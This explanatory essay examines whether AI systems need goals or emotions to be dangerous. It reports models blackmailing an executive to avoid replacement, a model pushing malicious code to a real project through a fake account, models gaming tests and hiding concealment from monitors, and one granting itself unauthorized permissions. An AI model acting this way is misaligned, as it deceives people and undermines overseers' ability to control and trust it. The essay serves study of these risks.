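An example shows the bias toward further choices. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, which appear one per day, and taking a prize ends the game. If Sia's desires are random, the first prize will be its favorite only one time in ten, so it will wait nine times in ten. Turner's reason for thinking that most goals favor avoiding shutdown is very similar.

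The bias toward keeping the same desires works similarly. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes, and Sia can reach two of them by keeping its desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

Gallow stressed that a bias toward further choices isn't an instinct for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round it survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will usually prefer it, even though it might die. He also pointed out that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than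 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

He concluded that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it at best weakly supports the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, was somewhat more favorable to the thesis in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* Tarsney agreed that it contains some truth, but thought it may not predict much, because we often can't tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thought it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

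The weakest part of Gallow's approach, as a guide to real AI systems, is the assumption of random desires. He acknowledged that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than something random, but he set this concern aside. Developers choose what they train systems to do. This could make real systems safer than Sia, if training gives them goals close to ours. It could also make them more dangerous, since companies want systems that pursue large, long-running goals and don't give up when something gets in the way.

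The coffee example doesn't depend on random goals. If we know a system's goal, how likely a shutdown is and what the system would have to give up to prevent one, we can work out whether it has an incentive to do so. But we may not know a trained system's goal.

### How much of a mind does the argument need?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people and their surroundings.

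To disable its off switch, the coffee robot needs a basic ability to compare plans, a model that includes the switch and what it does, and a physical way to disable it. If any of these is missing, the robot will leave the switch alone. For example, a robot whose model leaves out the switch won't try to disable it, however much weight it gives to delivering the coffee.

None of the conditions requires the system to feel anything, but they require much more than the minimal kind of functional goal that a thermostat has. So skeptics are right that the danger requires something mind-like, if by that they mean planning and knowledge of the world.

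Chess programs seem to be a counterexample to Omohundro's argument. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has pointed out that they became far better at chess than any person without becoming any harder to control. They have a goal and plan many moves ahead, but people have had no trouble switching them off.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, explains that a chess program such as AlphaZero has a goal confined to the board and searches for good moves only there. Threatening its opponent isn't a move in chess, so the program can't consider it, and the post argues that more computing power wouldn't change this.

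This is correct, and it refutes the claim that a system becomes dangerous just by getting better at pursuing a goal. Omohundro's example is misleading on this point because his robot could hire tutors and spend money, so it was already planning in the wider world. A program that plans only on the board meets just one of Carlsmith's conditions, planning, and only within the game.

The post concedes that if the search did include actions outside the game, we should expect it to find the kinds of tactics Omohundro described. It says that if we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The post dismisses this scenario as begging the question, because somebody would have to widen the search on purpose. But AI companies have already done that by building agents that can read email, write code and use the web.

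### Can useful AI do without goals?

If goals are the source of the problem, one solution might be to build AI without them, which Bengio has been working on. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he warned that a system can form dangerous subgoals while pursuing goals that people gave it, and wrote that the safest kind of AI he could imagine would have no agency. He later founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop safer kinds of AI.

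He thinks today's systems already have goals that nobody gave them. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that training an AI is like raising a baby tiger, because you choose its experiences but don't know whether it will grow up friendly or dangerous. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described two ways unintended goals arise. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and he thinks they pick up our wish to survive from it. Developers then train the models with rewards, which encourages them to find instrumental subgoals and to cheat.

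Only the training with rewards fits Omohundro's argument. Bengio thinks imitation matters too, because researchers have seen AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It's hard to see how that would help a system with its own task, but humans tend to protect others like themselves. If he is right, a system could resist being switched off without having worked out that this would help it achieve a goal.

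Bengio's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict outcomes but don't favor any of them. Its training data would distinguish established facts from things that somebody said. Given a text that says the Earth is flat, the system would look for possible reasons why a person wrote it, including that the person was wrong. Developers could then ask it what is true, not just what a person would say.

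LeCun rejected the whole idea in February 2026, after Bengio spoke about it at an AI summit in Delhi. In a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes, he wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason: they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants AI systems that can only fulfill the goals we give them, within guardrails that their design prevents them from breaking.

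Some of this disagreement comes from the word "objective." Developers would train Bengio's predictor with the objective of making accurate predictions, but that doesn't mean it would have a functional goal in the world. For example, developers train a weather model to reduce its forecasting errors, and it doesn't try to make the weather easier to forecast. LeCun is right that a useful system needs an objective in training, but the weather model is useful without pursuing a goal.

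LeCun has a stronger case about systems that act. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he described the AI he wants to build, in which people specify a target state and the system uses its model of the world to find a series of actions that leads there. That is planning in Carlsmith's sense, so the guardrails are extremely important. LeCun told TIME that designing them is easier than people have made out, because it resembles writing laws for people. I don't find that very comforting, since people are good at finding loopholes in laws.

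*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes his more detailed design, in which a fixed module computes a single number for how bad the current situation is and the agent tries to keep that number low over the long run. One advantage is that the module can't learn or change, so the agent can't reason its way out of its guardrails. But the designers would have to get the module right, which would put them in the same position as the person who set a penalty of 0.2 for the coffee robot.

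A different weakness of Bengio's plan is that a predictor can easily become part of an agent. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gave the example of an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. Relabeling its outputs as "moves" instead of "classifications" makes it a chess player without changing anything inside the model.

The same thing could happen with the coffee robot. Suppose an honest predictor gives the coffee a 90 percent chance of arriving if the robot leaves its switch alone, and a 100 percent chance if the robot disables it. The predictor doesn't favor either action, but a very simple program that gets a prediction for every available action and carries out the one with the highest number will disable the switch.

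Bengio accepts that a predictor can become an agent, and even plans to build one this way because companies and their customers want agents. His agent would also use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to satisfy a safety goal. That brings him closer to LeCun than their disagreement suggests, since both now propose agents that pursue goals within limits. LeCun would build the limits into the system's structure, while Bengio would have an honest predictor assess each action. Bengio recognizes that a capable enough agent might search for actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get chatbots to break their rules. As a partial solution, he proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its own assessments are, and reject a question when its answer would be too unreliable.

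## What have AI systems done so far, and did it take anything like a desire?

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a set of experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Language models in a simulated office blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. A year later, a newer Claude model attacked a real software project during a safety test. This is stronger evidence because the model tried to deceive real people.

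### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's researchers gave each model control of the email system at a fictional company, along with a goal such as advancing American competitiveness. The model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use the affair. It could argue against being replaced, do nothing, or threaten to reveal the affair.

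The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some other models used it much less often.

In the story, the company was about to replace the model, and the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. When the researchers removed both pressures, blackmail almost disappeared, so the models weren't simply inclined to blackmail anyone whose secrets they came across. Either pressure alone could still lead to harmful behavior, though. In a related scenario with the goal conflict but no threat of replacement, every model leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least some of the time.

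In the opposite variation, which is more relevant to desire, the researchers kept the threat of replacement but told the models that the new system would have the same goal. Many models still resorted to blackmail, though often at lower rates. The coffee robot, by contrast, would have no reason to disable its off switch if another robot were ready to deliver the same coffee.

So the simple argument for instrumental convergence doesn't explain this result. Some models may not have taken in what the researchers told them, since Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes wrongly stated that its replacement would have different goals. Or the models may have tended to avoid replacement regardless of their assigned goal. That would fit Bengio's suspicion that language models pick up our wish to survive by imitating human writing.

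In another variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is evidence against the view that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, but the model's statements may not reflect what drove its behavior.

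Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the milder options, and the facts in the inbox were implausibly convenient. The company also said it knew of no such case in real use. The models tested are now several generations old. In 2025, a critic could reasonably have asked for an example from outside a fictional office.

### An attack on a real project

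The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack using "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

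In the most serious run, an error in the task instructions put the intended route off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose owner had no connection to the exercise.

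Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to that project and emailed the developer to urge approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model used a fake account to vouch for it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake," appeared to fix them, and tried to put the malicious code back in. It was still trying when it reached its text output limit.

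The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, Scientific American reported. But AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an AI agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action," according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model targeted these people only because it thought they were fictional, telling it they were real should have stopped it.

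### What happened when researchers told the model the truth

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the evaluation. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

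With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked just as often. Even with all 16, it still attacked or prepared to attack in every trial.

Anthropic ran its own replays from several points in the original run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the figures, shown here beside AISI's.

| Start of the replay | What the researchers changed | Run by | What Mythos 5 did |
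|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing | Anthropic | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Anthropic | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Anthropic | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Anthropic | Stopped by itself in 5% |
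| Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications | AISI | Continued in 25 of 25 trials |
| Just before submitting the code | 16 clarifications and a section saying not to attack | AISI | Continued in 3 of 25 trials |

Anthropic's early replays seem to contradict AISI's result, since a note about harm cut the rate of attacks from 83 to 13 percent. The most likely reason is timing. The thought that people might get hurt usually stopped Mythos 5 if it came before the model had committed to the attack, but had almost no effect once the attack was under way. Anthropic suggested that a kind of "momentum" had built up by then. But the two teams also made different edits. Anthropic's early edit put the concern into the model's own reasoning, while AISI added facts to a summary, and the model may give more weight to its own earlier conclusions.

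In the last two rows, facts about who would get hurt didn't reduce the attacks, but an explicit prohibition stopped most of them. The prohibition still failed three times, which is alarming, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that a developer would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might carry more weight.

This bears on Andreessen's objection that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misunderstand us. Mythos 5 could often recognize and state that the attack was wrong by its makers' standards, but that knowledge didn't determine what it did in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training may have shaped the model's answers to direct questions better than its behavior on long, difficult tasks, though they would need to know much more about the training to be confident.

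Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said that it would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

They then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried in 1 percent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

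Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were stuck on test tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the break-in to the agents' efforts to solve those tasks, and named reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

### Was it a misunderstanding?

The most innocent explanation is that the models misread their instructions or their situation. If so, a model will stop once someone clears up the mistake.

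This fits some cases fairly well. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Its researchers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going.

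It doesn't fit Mythos 5 nearly as well. The error in AISI's instructions helped cause the incident, because it left the model without a permitted route that worked. But the model had noticed the limits. According to XenoSpectrum, in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions, the model tried to attack through the route the instructions prohibited. The clarifications in AISI's replays removed the misunderstanding about the maintainer but didn't stop the attack.

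Mythos 5's mistakes also all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of bad argument for that conclusion in the models' answers but no clearly invalid ones for the opposite conclusion. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a trap set by the exercise's designers, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the attack must be the intended one, which is circular. In 12 percent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

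Poor reasoning ability would have produced errors in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the task. Anthropic found something similar when it investigated an earlier attack by Mythos 5. When it showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding task, they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system, so the model was able to read the evidence correctly.

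### Were the models playing a part?

Language models imitate human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. According to the role-play explanation, a model in a scene that resembles one of these stories continues the scene as such stories usually go, without wanting anything.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that apparent deception and blackmail by AI models come largely from their ability to continue a narrative. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who pointed out that a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text that suits a rogue AI, just as it will produce declarations of love for a romance novel.

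People also tend to make such stories more frightening when they retell them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it and had lied about being a robot. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading." The researchers who ran the experiment had suggested hiring a worker. Gefter argues that our stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

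If role-play is the explanation, a model's behavior should change when the cues in the story change. This fits the blackmail experiments, where a secret affair, a cold-hearted executive and a five o'clock deadline resemble the plot of a thriller, and the model's most dramatic option is to use what it knows about the affair. Role-play also explains why a model might resist being replaced by one with the same goal, since AI characters in films rarely accept shutdown calmly. It might even explain why Mythos 5 answered one way and acted another, if it played a hacker in the exercise and a careful assistant when someone asked it a question.

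The theory has a harder time explaining what happened after AISI's clarifications. They changed the story from a hacking game to a crime against a stranger, but Mythos 5 kept attacking. A defender of the theory could say that the model was already too deep in the role of hacker to leave it. That's possible, but if a change in behavior counts as taking on a new role and no change counts as staying in the old one, the theory no longer predicts what a model will do.

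Newer Claude models also attack much less often than older ones, though both presumably learned from much the same human stories. So the stories can't fully explain the attacks, and later training, or an ability to recognize tests, must make a large difference.

### Cheating, persistence and learned goals

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. When developers train a model, they reward it for finishing tasks, but an automatic grader often can't distinguish an honest solution from a trick. A model that gets rewarded for tricks will learn to look for them. Similarly, if giving up never earns a reward, the model may learn to keep trying long after a sensible person would have reported that the task was impossible.

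This explanation predicts trouble mainly on tasks with a clear measure of success, especially when the honest way to succeed is blocked. Both the Mythos 5 incident and the Hugging Face intrusion fit this description. Such cheating also seems to be widespread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models AISI examined had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

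Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training affected the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose a model on a hard task concludes that a forbidden shortcut is acceptable, takes it and earns the reward. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to the shortcut, whether or not that reasoning was sound. After many such rewards, the model may tend to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

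Anthropic's search of its own training records supports this only in part. It found biased reasoning during training, but if the rewards were directly encouraging it, the rate should have risen as training went on, and it didn't. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behavior reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Reward hacking doesn't explain the blackmail experiments well. No one was scoring the models on whether they survived until the next day, and revealing an affair isn't a shortcut to completing any ordinary office task. Imitation explains the blackmail better, so the two best-known cases may well have different causes.

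The explanation that sounds most like a desire is a learned goal. Under this explanation, training gave the model a functional goal, and the model chose its actions because they served that goal. If this is right, we would expect the model to switch methods when one fails, ignore facts that don't affect success, and stop mainly when it can't find a way forward.

Mythos 5 did all of these things to some extent. It moved from permitted methods to malicious code, then to emails, then to a fake supporter. When it didn't complete an attack in the 100 simulated exercises, the main reasons it wrote down were practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet during the earlier incident that Anthropic investigated, it noted more than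 once that its next step would work either way.

Anthropic also said it hadn't seen this kind of social pressure on real people in earlier incidents or in its own evaluations. That makes it less likely that Mythos 5 was repeating a learned routine, though it doesn't rule that out. The model seems instead to have been pursuing an outcome flexibly, which the intentional stance is good at predicting. Someone who assumed only that Mythos 5 wanted to finish the exercise would have predicted its behavior better than someone who assumed it wanted to avoid harm.

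Reward hacking and a learned goal could both be involved, since rewarding a model for success by any means could teach it the goal of finishing by any means. But the evidence points to a narrow goal that came with the task. In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It also found no sign that Mythos 5 was after power or revenge. Neither reward hacking nor a learned goal requires the model to have felt anything.

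### Apes, and the danger of reading minds

Even this description may attribute too much to the model. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. They recalled that scientists fond of their animals had taken a few striking anecdotes as evidence of language. Closer study suggested that the apes were often copying their trainers or making signs to get food.

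Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in much of the work on AI. Researchers relied on anecdotes, left out control conditions, had no clear theory of what scheming is, and used words such as "wants" and "pretends" where a plainer description would do. Summerfield and colleagues argued that evidence for such a serious claim should meet the normal standards of science, not that AI is safe.

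The evidence in the two main cases is stronger than in most. Anthropic's blackmail study had a control condition in which blackmail nearly disappeared, which is one of the study's most useful results. AISI changed one set of facts at a time and compared several models over hundreds of trials. But both teams relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to verify it.

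Summerfield and colleagues' warning against reading too much into a model also applies when the model's account of its behavior would excuse it. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. Further tests suggested that Claude's reasoning had been biased all along toward concluding that the targets were simulated.

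### Does the explanation matter?

It made no difference to the maintainer whether Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal, repeating a habit from training or playing a hacker in a story, because the malicious code would have done the same damage. Boudry may be right that it is too early to infer deception from such behavior, if deception requires an intention, but a real person still received the emails and had to work out that they were false.

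The explanation affects where we should expect the next incident. If the cause was a misunderstanding, it will come where instructions are vague or wrong. If it was role-play, trouble is most likely in situations that resemble a familiar plot, and most office work doesn't resemble one. Reward hacking and a learned goal of finishing the task are more worrying in commercial use, because companies give agents long, difficult jobs and want them to persist.

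The remedies also differ. Clearer instructions would help prevent misunderstandings, and did help with Opus 4.7. Developers could address role-play by changing the stories in the training text or training the model to stay in the character of a decent assistant. They have to address reward hacking by finding and fixing the training tasks that reward tricks, as Anthropic says it is doing. If a model still had a goal after all of this, developers would need to place limits outside the model.

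Some of those limits work regardless of the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Anthropic found that monitors able to block actions in real time reliably catch this kind of attack. Monitors that look for bad intentions in a model's reasoning are less dependable. One of Anthropic's would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

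The hardest disagreement to settle is over why newer Claude models attack so rarely. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason. AISI's researchers can't rule out that the models have just become better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises, while the newer models did this much more often. If they held back because they suspected a test, we can't infer much from their low attack rates about what they would do on a real job that doesn't look like one.

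## Would emotions make an AI system more dangerous or less?

An emotion can change how a system pursues its goal, including how fast it acts and whether it stops to think. Two travelers late for the same flight have the same goal, but the one who panics is more likely to run a red light. A system with a goal can be dangerous without anything like panic, as the coffee robot is, but emotion-like states could still make it more or less dangerous.

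People who argue that emotions would make an AI system more dangerous usually start with fear and anger. A frightened coffee robot might disable its off switch even when it had no coffee to deliver, and an angry one might attack the person who had reached for the switch. Rivalry could lead an AI system to harm people or other AI systems when it had nothing to gain.

But emotions also hold people back. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that anger moves people toward confrontation, whereas fear moves them to avoid danger and guilt to repair harm they have done. A machine with no emotions would lack guilt as well as anger.

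### The comparison with psychopaths

In an essay for The Conversation, Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, argued that an AI without emotion, empathy and a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath." If people gave such a system the power to solve the climate crisis, he wrote, it might start by drastically reducing the human population, because it would have no aversion to causing harm. He was comfortable with AI as an adviser but not with AI that carries out its own decisions.

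People with psychopathy can often say that an act is wrong and do it anyway, which suggests that knowing the rules isn't enough to restrain someone. Mythos 5 behaved a little like this when it acknowledged that its attack would harm a real person and then continued.

But psychologists use the term "psychopathy" for a lack of remorse and empathy together with traits such as impulsiveness and a readiness to exploit others. People with psychopathy still want money, status and excitement, and they can get very angry. They have ordinary human drives with less to restrain them. A pocket calculator has no empathy either, but nobody fears it, because it has no drives to restrain. A machine without emotions would lack remorse and empathy too, but it wouldn't have the drives unless its training produced something like them.

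Instructions and well-chosen goals could also restrain an AI system. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, an explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, so it did much of what Thierry would rely on empathy to do. His climate example also depends on a badly chosen goal. A system that gave enough weight to human lives would reject the plan even if it felt nothing for the people involved.

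Thierry assumed that AI has no emotions. That may be true of felt emotions, but researchers have since found emotion-like states in language models.

### Desperation and calm in Claude

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "brooding," and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of internal activity characteristic of each emotion, which they called an emotion vector. Researchers can measure how active a vector is and can strengthen or weaken it, which is called steering.

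The researchers tested whether the vectors responded to more than emotional words. They wrote messages in which a user had taken Tylenol and wanted advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active.

They then looked at a version of the blackmail scenario. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. The researchers used steering to find out whether desperation was contributing to the decision or just accompanying it. Without steering, the model used blackmail 22 percent of the time. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised this to 72 percent, and that steering it the other way reduced it to zero. The model tested was an early,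 unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely uses blackmail.

Desperation had a similar effect on reward hacking. In one task, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a trick that would work only on the test cases, and subsided once the trick passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, the model cheated more when this vector was strengthened and less when the "calm" vector was.

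When the researchers weakened "calm," the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, and in those cases anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the desperation. Anthropic therefore warns against training models to suppress emotional expression, since they might learn to hide these states without losing them.

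The company also says none of this shows whether language models feel anything. It compares the model to a method actor. A model learns about emotions because it has to predict human writing, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train it to play an assistant, and it may use this knowledge to predict how that character would react.

### When calm made things worse

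Anthropic found nearly the opposite pattern in another experiment, described in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each session off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there.

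Strengthening the model's "peaceful" or "relaxed" emotion vectors made it less likely to stop and think, and more likely to do damage. Strengthening its frustration or paranoia vectors had the opposite effect. Without any such steering, positive emotion vectors were still more active before a destructive step than before a pause to think.

| Change | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail and cheating |
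| More "calm" | Sonnet 4.5 | Less blackmail and cheating |
| Moderately more "angry" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail |
| Much more "angry" | Sonnet 4.5 | Told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage |
| Less "nervous" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail |
| More "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Mythos Preview | More destructive actions |
| More frustration or paranoia | Mythos Preview | Fewer destructive actions |

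These results don't necessarily conflict, because the same emotion can have different effects in different situations. In the blackmail and cheating tests, the model was under pressure, and desperation made the pressure worse. In the coding sessions, the model was careless, and unease made it more careful. Similarly, a relaxed driver is less likely to speed when late for a flight but may be more likely to overlook a stop sign. The experiments also used different models, which could explain part of the difference.

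Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes from Aristotle the standard that a good character feels the right things, toward the right objects, at the right times. By that standard, developers should want a model to have something like unease before it deletes a database and something like calm after a test fails, rather than constant calm. That is much harder to achieve than strengthening or weakening a single state.

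### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) doubts that the vectors capture what drives the behavior. A desperate character in a story is usually also running out of options, so a vector derived from such stories might represent the situation rather than the emotion. The model might then cheat because cheating is what tends to come next in that situation. If so, steering with "desperate" would work only to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together.

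Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet strengthening either made Mythos Preview more careful. This makes sense if both lead the model to treat the situation as calling for care. Peiris also finds it odd that desperation could cause cheating without making the text look desperate, and that a "satisfied" vector rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. These points are weaker, because people can hide desperation and are often satisfied with incorrect proofs.

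Two cases in the system card could help settle the question. In one, an earlier version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself afterward. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up and used it, but stated a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic used a method that doesn't start from emotion words and found internal activity related to concealment and avoiding suspicion, but didn't report the activity of the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring it, because if it didn't change in these cases, a monitor that checks for desperation would miss a model that was hiding what it had done.

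Goldenberg and Gross argue differently that Claude merely represents the concept of fear, which affects its output just as any other part of the context would. When a person is afraid, by contrast, attention narrows, decisions speed up, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language model had emotions, even without a body or conscious feeling, if its emotion-like states produced sustained changes in how it processed information.

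The Mythos Preview experiment is fairly close to one such change, because steering affected whether the model deliberated before it acted. But Goldenberg and Gross are right about duration, since Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, including a fictional character's, and don't record a lasting mood.

Whether we call these states emotions matters little for safety. If strengthening one can more than triple the rate of blackmail, developers should pay attention to it. Peiris's question matters more than the label because it affects what developers should monitor. Emotion readings may also depend on who is asking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos* that Mythos 5's readings showed more joy and less fear when a question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team.

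Outside researchers have begun to check the method. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine small models it tested. That result concerns how strongly the target emotion registered, so it doesn't confirm the effects on blackmail and cheating. The blogger jyhong pointed out in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* that Anthropic had released no code and had studied only one closed model. jyhong repeated part of the work on the open model Llama 3.1.

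Emotional influence doesn't require access to a model's internals. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that emotional context can change an AI agent's decisions even when nobody intends to manipulate the agent.

### Building in guilt

If guilt restrains people, engineers could try to give machines something like it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated survival game. Four copies of a language model each had to make its power supply last 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which their instructions said supplied hospitals and homes.

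Mohammadi and Yavari then added a "guilt" number that rose whenever an agent used the grid, and a "satisfaction" number that rose when it shared power or spent time with the others. Once guilt was high enough, the agent received a message saying that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. When power was scarce, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 69 to 15 percent of turns, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 60 to 13 percent. Some agents apologized and gave power to others.

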